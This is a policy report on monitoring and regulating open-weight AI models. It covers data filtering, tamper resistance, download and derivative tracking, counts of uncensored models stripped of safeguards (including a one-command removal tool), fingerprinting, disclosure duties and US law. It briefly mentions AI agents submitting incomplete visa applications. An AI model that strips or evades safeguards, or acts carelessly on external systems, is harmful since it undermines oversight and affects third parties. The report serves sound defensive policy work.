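Filtering training data may become less effective as models grow. Larger models may learn more from each document, so the few that slip past a filter could matter more. Filters also have to work in many languages. A harder problem is that a model might infer something dangerous from documents that are each harmless. Developers may discover that filtering failed only after an expensive training run, and they would then have to train the model again.

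Testing how well safeguards resist tampering is also difficult. In most studies, researchers attack models by fine-tuning them, but people also merge models, compress them and delete parts of them, and any of these changes can weaken safeguards. A defence that survives one attack often fails against another, and small changes in the training settings can alter the result. Researchers have not agreed on whether to measure resistance in training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, so a government can't easily compare two developers' claims.

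Developers have little commercial reason to make their models resist tampering. Of the ten model families in the survey, six had developers who reported, at least briefly, filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have done more than they reported.

### Who could run the tests, and at what cost

A university could afford the cheapest tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that even an attack lasting thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If the cost rose in proportion to a model's size, the same attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Some of the software is already available, since Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit for others to use and extend.

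An evaluation like OpenAI's is much more expensive, at $1 million to $10 million in computing. That would add 0.5 to 5 percent to the cost of a model that took $200 million to develop. A company with that kind of budget can afford the test, but the same sum would be a heavy burden for a small developer that fine-tunes other people's models. The specialist data costs extra. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write the problems and had twelve experts with doctorates and laboratory experience answer them to set a human baseline.

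The developer is usually best placed to test how dangerous an altered model could become, because it has the training software, engineers who know the model, and access to the weights before anyone else. But it also has an interest in a reassuring result, and a half-hearted attempt to make the model dangerous will produce one. An outside tester would need to see how much effort the developer put into the attempt, as well as the final scores.

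Government institutes have less of a conflict of interest and may have classified information about weapons that is unavailable to companies. UK AISI's part in *Deep Ignorance* shows that its staff can work on training experiments, at least with small models. Retraining a model with trillions of weights would require far more chips and engineers experienced at that scale. An institute could hire a contractor for the computing, but it would have to protect the altered model from theft. A stolen copy would spare an attacker the most difficult part of the work, which is why OpenAI kept its altered models private and described its methods only in outline.

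## What can be tracked after the weights are released?

People who strip a model's safeguards often post the modified model online, where governments can count the copies. Download sites, hosting companies, cloud providers and criminal investigators also have evidence of how people use open models, but each has only part of it.

### A million downloads

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests one of a small set of files, such as a model's configuration file. According to its *Models Download Stats*, this avoids counting one download several times when a model's weights fill several files. The count measures how often computers requested a model, but not who requested it or how they used it.

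Software makes many of these download requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Download counts can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large company can download a model once and run its own copy indefinitely. Cloud services also keep copies, and people can download models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

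If, for example, 300 automated test systems each download a small model 100 times a day, they account for 900,000 of its downloads in a 30-day month.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads shown on Hugging Face | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| People who downloaded it there | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| People who got a copy from another account or site | 0 | 30,000 |
| People who use a copy that their employer downloaded | 0 | 2,000 |
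| People who use it through a hosting company | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total users | 40,000 | 240,000 |

The small model has 100 times as many downloads but only a sixth as many users.

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. In the example, this method would cut the count of automated downloads from 900,000 to 9,000, but it would still miss the 232,000 people who used the large model without downloading it from its own page.

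Something similar happened with MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025. By January it was producing 27.2 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to different models, but Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in its downloads. They still argue that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use. That is probably true of broad trends, such as the shift towards Chinese models, but download counts can be badly misleading about a single model, as they were for MiMo.

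Downloads and fine-tuning are also highly concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of about 714,000 models accounted for 80 percent of downloads, and that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 percent of fine-tuned versions. A small team could therefore follow most of the recorded activity, but it could still miss a dangerous model that only a few people downloaded.

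### Tracing a model's parents

People who upload an altered model to Hugging Face can label it with the name of the model they started from. Lambert and Brand used these labels to estimate that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen models. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted the figures for June 2024. The accuracy of the labels also depends on uploaders being honest.

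A more reliable method is to compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays measurably closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that comparing two models takes little compute, but that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day.

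A government would only need to compare new uploads with the models it considered dangerous, rather than mapping how all models are related. With 5,000 uploads a day and 20 dangerous models, it would make 100,000 comparisons a day. The number of comparisons is a smaller problem than the limits of current methods, which struggle with models merged from several parents, models trained on another model's answers, and models whose origin the uploader has deliberately disguised.

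### Counting uncensored copies

The most detailed recent count of models with their safeguards removed is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. It found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30 percent as false matches.

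The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The people who removed safeguards were mostly not the people who made the compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards, and most of them published only one model. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies.

These copies make it hard to remove a model from circulation. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, from which other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies. Deleting huihui-ai's account would leave those copies online. Hugging Face no longer hosts Triangle104, the second-largest maker of compressed copies, or its models, but 10a Labs says copies of Triangle104's 936 uncensored files survive elsewhere.

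Removing safeguards also became much easier in November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to one typed command. The number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Heretic accounted for roughly half of them, so it may not explain the whole increase.

To see how people used these models, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended them. It classified 411 of these as openly malicious, including hacking tools, fraud tools and nine dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of about seven each. Stars are a rough sign of interest, so many of the applications may have had few users.

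The counts are approximate. 10a Labs used one AI classifier and did not have people check its accuracy. It counted pages on Hugging Face, so two pages could hold the same weights, and it did not search ModelScope or private collections. It cites two other studies from 2025, which used different methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models. All three counts are in the thousands, but none of them measures how many people use the models for harm.

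### What hosts and cloud providers can see

A company that hosts an open model can see every request, along with the customer's account and payment details, but the public gets only totals. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten most-used open models each month, but no information on what people used them for. Models outside the top ten show up as zero, so the fall in Meta's share from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August doesn't necessarily mean that people had stopped using its models.

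A cloud provider that rents out bare machines sees less. It knows who pays and how many chips they use, but normally does not inspect the software they run. Customer checks can expose a false identity or a buyer legally barred from renting, but they are much worse at exposing a real company that runs a model for a harmful purpose.

People who run models on their own machines sometimes leave them open to the internet, where researchers can find them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for exposed machines running Ollama, a free program for running open models. SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines. They found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days, according to TechInformed. A little over 30 percent were in China, and nearly half let the model use outside tools, according to The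 Hacker News (2026).

Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a much lower figure of 10,600 machines from a separate search. The difference is poor evidence of growth, because a total that accumulates over 293 days will exceed a count at one moment. Both searches also miss the people who matter most. Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, and a careful criminal would leave that setting alone.

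### Large models and small ones

Frontier-size models are easier to track because few people have the hardware to run them. The memory that the weights need is a simple calculation:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | One or two servers with eight AI chips each |
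| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | One such server, or slowly on a very large workstation |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 14 GB | One good graphics card |
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at a useful speed must buy or rent data-centre equipment, which leaves a record with a seller or cloud provider. These records can narrow the search for someone misusing the model but do not identify them, because thousands of ordinary businesses rent the same kind of servers. Running a small model leaves no such record, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

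Compression weakens this advantage, as the table shows. It also moves downloads away from the developer's own page. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, an account that repackages other developers' models for home computers had the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, according to Longpre and colleagues. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 percent.

Distillation can shrink a model much further. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights. Two of these smaller models have 32 billion and 70 billion weights. By May 2026, people had downloaded those two a total of 29.3 million times, compared with 24.8 million for R1 itself. The small models are weaker than R1, but a government that monitored only data centres would miss everyone who ran them at home.

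### Fingerprints and watermarks

A watermark in a model's output is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret rule splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software slightly favours one half. Someone who knows the rule can then check a text by counting the words that come from the favoured half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 should come from that half, and the chance of 140 or more is less than one in 100 million.

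This works for a closed model because the company runs the software that favours one half. Someone who downloads open weights can leave that software out, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model can then make the pattern undetectable.

A fingerprint marks the model instead of its output. For example, a developer can train the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. An investigator who suspects that a criminal chatbot runs on that model can ask the question and check for that reply. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat fingerprints with some effort, but that fingerprints make anonymous misuse harder. A fingerprint can identify the model but not who is using it, because everyone downloads the same weights.

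Developers rarely report using watermarks or fingerprints to trace their models. *Open Technical Problems* surveyed ten popular model families and found no mention of these or any other tracing method in the developers' reports.

### Evidence from crimes

Four other sources record misuse or attempted misuse more directly.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
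| Incident databases | Harms that reached the news or that someone reported | Non-profit groups and international bodies | Unreported harms, and often the name of the model |
| Criminal forums and chat channels | Tools that criminals sell and recommend | Security companies and police | Private groups, and whether the tools work |
| Investigations and police cases | Files, logs and sometimes the model itself | Police and security companies | Everyone who avoids detection |
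| Bans on closed services | What customers asked a closed model to do | The closed developers | People who used an open model from the start |

Investigations give the best evidence about individual cases, though usually only after the harm has occurred. Investigators who seize a computer or find an attacker's logs can often tell which model the attacker used and what it contributed, as Unit 42 did with the hacker in Zhuhai. With enough cases, investigations can also reveal a pattern. *Open Technical Problems* cites findings from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, among its evidence that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

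Demand appears sooner on forums, but sellers there have an incentive to exaggerate. Many buyers never run a model themselves. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to Telegram, many of which let people use an uncensored model by messaging a bot.

Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of closed services as a guide to what people probably do with similar open models. This should work fairly well for spotting new methods, because a criminal who finds a useful trick on one model can try it on another. It is a poor guide to the amount of misuse, because better filters on closed models might push criminals towards open ones. Bans on closed services could then fall while misuse rises undetected.

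### Hugging Face and its new owner

Hugging Face holds more of this evidence than any other organisation. It had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models in September 2026, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. It can also remove models and accounts based on what it finds. *Open Technical Problems* says that such platforms struggle to find all the models that break their rules, partly because nobody has an efficient way to test thousands of them.

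Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open to the whole industry and will not require Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

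Monitoring could improve or get worse as a result. Nvidia has far more money to spend on scanning uploads, and it needs the US government's permission to export chips, which may make it cooperative. But it would profit from wide use of open models because it sells the hardware they run on, and it would hold download records for models that compete with its own. If Chinese developers or privacy-minded users moved to ModelScope in response, American and European governments would have less information than they do now.

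### The privacy objection

Many people choose open models for privacy. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to hide an interest in a particular model. A government list of who downloaded which models could expose them and discourage legitimate security research. It might also catch few serious criminals, since they could use a false name or get a copy from a friend.

Hugging Face has shown some sympathy for this view. In *Analytics for model downloads*, a thread on the company's forum, James asked who was using his organisation's model. Someone who appears to work for Hugging Face replied that, for privacy reasons, the company did not log which user downloaded which model. But it must keep some information that distinguishes users, since Longpre and colleagues could count one download per user per day. It also sells publishers anonymized records of individual requests, according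 to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that most useful signals can be collected without naming users. Uncensored models are already public, and a hosting company could report, without identifying anyone, that it blocked 400 attempts to write malware with a certain model. Police could still seek a court order for a specific customer's records.

This answers the objection to aggregate reports, but it does not justify a register of everyone who downloads a model. Even anonymous data about the largest models needs careful handling, because if only a few organisations in a country can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a report on its use there may reveal who they are.

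### Signals for an early warning

An early-warning system needs signals that arrive quickly and point to a particular model, and scans of new uploads provide them. If a worst-case evaluation found a new open model dangerous, a government could check each day's uploads for modified versions of it. It could record the dates of three steps that each put the model within reach of more people: the first uncensored version, the first version compressed enough to fit on one computer, and the model's release through Ollama.

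Such scans can detect a change within weeks. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's uncensored originals. A government running the same search monthly would have known by early December that removing safeguards had become much easier.

The next most useful signal would be regular totals of the misuse attempts blocked by hosting companies and developers of closed models, because these can show what people are attempting before anyone succeeds. Governments would need the companies to report these totals in a common format. Incident reports and police cases mostly come too late to give warning, but they can show which earlier signals were worth acting on. Download counts are useful mainly for following trends, and only after someone removes the automated requests.

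None of this would reveal a well-funded group that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers. Governments have a better chance of preparing for such a group if they learn what the model can do before its developer publishes the weights.

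## What would a government need developers to tell it?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can learn a lot without asking the developer. It can count the weights from the files. Testers can measure what the model can do, both with its refusals intact and with them removed, and can usually tell whether it is an altered copy of another public model.

They cannot work out how the developer made the model. One missing fact is the training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common rule of thumb for it is:

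training computation ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Suppose a published model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, and training it on 20 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10^25. The EU's disclosure duties for the riskiest models apply mainly above 10^25 operations, and California's above 10^26, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The published files could therefore belong to a model above or below the EU threshold, and only the developer knows for certain which.

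A government also can't tell from the weights which documents the developer filtered out of the training data, whether the developer trained the model on answers from a rival's model, or whether someone stole a copy before the release.

### Nine things to ask for

| Information | What a government could do with it | Best time to get it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned release | Reserve testers and computers, and alert defenders | At least a month before release | A short form, and the risk that rivals hear of the launch |
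| Access to the model | Test it while the developer can still change its plans | Three to four weeks before | Engineers' time, and the risk of a leak |
| A version without refusal training | Measure ability without having to remove refusals first | Together with access | Little, if the developer saved one during training |
| Worst-case test results | Learn what a skilled attacker could get from the model | Before the developer decides to publish | Up to $10 million in computing for a thorough study |
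| Training computation | Decide which rules apply, and forecast later models | At the end of training | Almost nothing, though rivals would like to know it |
| Filtering of hazardous data | Judge what knowledge an attacker would have to add | Together with access | A few pages, if the developer kept records |
| Use of other models' outputs | Predict how fast open models will catch up | Together with the notice | Little work, but possible legal trouble |
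| Security of the weights | Judge whether someone may already have a copy | Before and during testing | A security audit |
| Incidents and known derivatives | Warn victims and hosting companies | Within days, for as long as people use the model | Permanent staff |

Testing the version without refusal training answers a common objection to reviewing open models, which is that reviewing the guarded model is pointless because criminals will use a copy without the guardrails. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this objection and reports that people can sometimes strip out the guardrails in minutes. CAISI already planned to test models without guardrails under its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*.

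Incident reports from an open-weight developer are less useful than those from a closed one, because the open-weight developer sees only what happens on its own service. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, head of the US government's new Super Intelligence Force, said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. His example was Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A reporting duty for open models would also need to cover the companies that host them.

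### Why the last weeks matter most

Early access to a model loses nearly all its value on release day, because the government can then download the same weights as everyone else. The time it gains is easy to calculate:

days left to act = days of early access − days of testing

If testing takes 20 days and the government gets the model 30 days early, it has 10 days to act on the results before the weights are released. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching the model on its own service. If the government gets a model only 12 days early, the results arrive eight days too late to affect the release.

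During those 10 days, the developer could postpone publication, release the model in stages or try to remove a dangerous ability. Software companies could fix the flaws testers had found. After publication, only defenders such as these companies can still do something useful. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of its 2024 report, advised the US government to collect evidence on open models, evaluate it and then act. To influence a model's release, officials have to finish collecting and evaluating evidence before release day.

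Getting the model much earlier is of limited help because the model is still changing at that stage. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training methods or the tools the model can use.

Information about how a developer built a model stays useful for longer. A government that knows how much computation and filtering went into this year's models can make a better guess about next year's.

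### A 30-day review of one model

Suppose a company plans to publish a model with 600 billion weights and agrees to let a government institute examine it first. The company has already run its own worst-case tests.

| Days | Who receives what | What the testers do | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The institute gets the notice, the weights, a version without refusal training and the company's results | Check that the model runs properly | Which hazards to test |
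| 4–10 | The company gets the first scores | Compare both versions with the best open and closed models | Whether the company can publish early |
| 11–22 | Weapons and security specialists get the model's most worrying answers | Retrain a copy for the hazards that remain | Whether to warn any software makers |
| 23–26 | The company gets the results, without any classified parts | Repeat tests that the company disputes | Whether to publish, change the model, release it in stages or wait |
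| 27–30 | Hosting companies get a warning and the public gets a summary | Prepare to search for altered copies | The release date |

By day 10, the model without refusals matches existing open models on biology tests, so the testers stop testing biology. It beats every open model at hacking. By day 20, a retrained copy has found a dozen unknown flaws in a widely used file-sharing program. The institute tells the program's maker, which needs three weeks to write the fixes and get customers to install them, so the AI company moves the model's release from day 30 to day 41. Without the review, the maker would probably have started work only after attackers had the same model.

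In a voluntary review like this one, the company could refuse to wait. The institute's warning would still give the maker a 10-day head start.

Thirty days is tight, given that CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 took 22 days and did not involve retraining the model for misuse. An institute could meet the deadline only if the company did most of the worst-case testing beforehand and the institute repeated the most important parts. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how informative and how burdensome each test is, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Stopping the biology tests on day 10 follows the same principle.

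A month-long review is a long delay for a developer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 exactly 30 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back that long, it would have released it on the day a stronger competing model appeared. A developer can reduce the harm to its business by selling hosted access to the model during the review.

### Public reports, confidential reports and direct access

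A public report is useful to the most people, because hospitals choosing a model, hosting companies, researchers and foreign governments can all read it, and any of them may notice a mistake. A bill in the US House would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require public summaries of training data, details of training computation and an account of a model's precautions on subjects such as biological weapons, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in September that senators were working on a disclosure measure that the FTC would also enforce.

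Some information is too dangerous to publish and is better reported to a government in confidence. An attacker could use a detailed list of the documents filtered out of a model's training data to work out what to add back, and a thief could use a description of weak points in a company's security. Outsiders can't check a confidential report, though, and officials may not have the staff to do so. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a certain way, such as without certain data. These proofs still take far too much computing power for a large model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

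Government testers with direct access to a model don't have to trust the developer's account of what it can do. They need more access than the British and American institutes had to Kimi K3 before its release. Giving testers the weights creates a risk of theft, but an open developer has less to lose than a closed one because it is about to publish the weights anyway.

Confidential reports can also cover models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what such a model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards it has and who oversees it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a related proposal in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Reports on the internal models of companies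 that don't release their weights would give governments more time to prepare for open models with the same abilities.

### What governments know and developers don't

A company can test whether its model explains a step in making a weapon, but it may not know whether that is the step where terrorists get stuck. Intelligence agencies sometimes know this, and they may also know which software flaws hostile states are exploiting and which groups have the money to retrain a large model.

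An institute can share some of this without revealing its sources. It could brief staff who hold security clearances, give the company a general description of the attacker to imitate, or run a secret test itself and return only the score. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers write down their assumptions about attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Officials could then correct unrealistic assumptions before the company spends millions of dollars on the wrong test.

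This works best between a government and companies it trusts. American officials are unlikely to brief Moonshot's engineers on weapons intelligence, although Moonshot's models are among those they worry about most. They could still warn the company that its model had passed a risk threshold in a particular field, but even then the Chinese government would learn something about what Americans consider dangerous.

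Developers also have reasons to distrust the government. A commentary in Semafor argued that the real use of early testing is to give the US government a head start, including in offensive hacking. A company might fear that officials would keep a newly discovered flaw for their own spies instead of telling the software's maker. Published rules on what testers do with such flaws would help ease that fear. But the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September 2026, a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

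### What open developers disclose now

A developer usually describes an open model in a model card, a page published alongside the weights. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, 75 percent had some safety information, and 21 percent had an acceptable-use policy. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how the developer had tested it. Developers rarely disclosed whether they had trained on another model's outputs.

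More popular models did not have better documentation. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how often the cards mentioned governance-related terms. Counting words is a crude measure of documentation quality, however. Many heavily downloaded models are also small, so the study is a better guide to ordinary open models than to frontier ones.

Technical reports contain more detail, but they also leave out much of what a government would want. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that IBM devoted a section to filtering or selecting training data for safety, while Alibaba and Google devoted one to three sentences to it. DeepSeek's report on R1 and Z.ai's on GLM-4.5 did not mention it. None of the ten reports surveyed described a staged release. Some developers have since become more careful. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3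 before it published the weights, and the American start-up Thinking Machines commits to safety testing and staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though the researchers had also made several indicators more demanding (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The five open developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. Without IBM, the open average would drop to about 39, so publishing weights evidently does not make a company disclose much else.

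The index covers subjects such as energy use and working conditions, so a company can score high without disclosing what a security agency needs. IBM's report on its Granite model did not mention any test of what an attacker could do by altering the weights. OpenAI scored far lower than IBM overall but published a paper on that question for gpt-oss. The index also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the most important open developers of 2026.

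Some companies promise to inform governments as part of their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for such a promise. The company said it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, possibly including test results and plans for reducing the risk. That information would be useful, but the company kept the right to decide whether to share it and set no deadline.

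### Who should have to report

A rule written for Moonshot could do damage if it also applied to a university laboratory. If the paperwork and testing cost $200,000 per model, they would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a $200 million model but 10 percent to the cost of a $2 million one. A non-profit might respond by publishing less, and the public would lose some of the safety research that depends on open models.

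A threshold based on training computation would exempt most small developers. Training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.5% of the EU's threshold. A big public research project can come close to that threshold, since training 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Developers can calculate these totals in advance, so they know early whether a rule applies. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of it, and distillation can give a small model some of a large one's skills.

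A revenue test is easy to check and would exempt universities, but a company with few sales can still publish a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed US security reviews for companies that either spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that gives its models away.

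A capability threshold comes closest to the real concern. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and simplified tests for those well below it. But nobody knows which group a model belongs in until someone has tested it.

Using both a computation threshold and capability tests would avoid much of this difficulty. A developer above the threshold would file a short notice and run a few inexpensive tests. Only a model that did better than existing open models in a dangerous field would go through the full 30-day review. A government could also ask for the inexpensive tests from anyone who trains a smaller model for hacking or hazardous biology, since such a model might fall below the threshold.

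The House bill would give small and new businesses a three-month grace period and a technical expert to consult. It would also exempt fully open-source models. The exemption makes sense for consumer protection, because anyone can inspect such a model's training data, but less so for security, because publishing the data and code doesn't stop an attacker from using the model. Few open-weight models would qualify anyway.

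## What can governments already require of open developers?

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom guarantees a government a month's access to an open-weight model before its publication. The EU has the strongest powers and can fine a developer anywhere in the world that offers a model to Europeans and refuses to answer questions about it. In the United States, individual states set the binding rules for frontier models, while the federal government relies mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. Britain also relies on cooperation, and China regulates public AI services rather than the publication of weights.

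A foreign developer that only uploads weights is the hardest for any of these governments to regulate. It may have no office, customers or bank account in the country, only files on Hugging Face. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell hosted access to their models, which gives foreign regulators slightly more leverage over them.

### The American reporting duty of 2023

In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information about it for national defence.

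The order required companies to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of tests in which experts imitated attackers. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Open-weight models were not exempt. Because the order covered training that was still under way, the government could have learned about a large open model well before its release.

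In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. The proposal covered American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States, so a Beijing company that only uploaded weights would not have had to report.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try to use it the same way if Congress keeps it in force. Companies could then ask a court whether a law about defence production allows that use.

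### Voluntary access for up to 30 days

Developers' participation is voluntary under Trump's own order of 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, runs classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Those partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

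The order sets a maximum of 30 days for early government access. A draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences, permits or clearance for new models. A developer that offers less time, or none, breaks no rule. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden nevertheless advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and thought the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

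The order is poorly suited to open releases. A closed developer can give its model to government testers, then to trusted partners, then to the public, and it can stop at any stage. A developer that publishes weights reaches everyone at once, so a review that lasted until trusted partners got the model would have to end before publication. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology would not become a covered model, however much it could help someone make a pathogen.

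### Which open models did the White House exempt?

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials described it to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August, and press accounts differ on what the officials decided about open weights. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, says the framework will not subject Chinese companies' open-weight models to government testing. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt.

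The exemption most likely covers all open-weight models. Later, the Bloomberg report describes a decision "to spare open-weight models" without mentioning nationality, and it notes that some American companies also offer them. If the exemption is general, each account correctly describes part of it. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check the text to confirm this.

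The exemption changes very little for Chinese developers. The programme was voluntary, and Moonshot was already unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) can still download Chinese models after release. The exemption matters more for American open developers such as Amazon and Thinking Machines, because the government no longer expects them to offer early access under the programme. They can still arrange tests with CAISSI separately.

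The White House also obtained a voluntary agreement from the largest American companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. None of the developers of the eight leading open-weight models in mid-November had signed it, although three signatories, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published the weights of less capable models.

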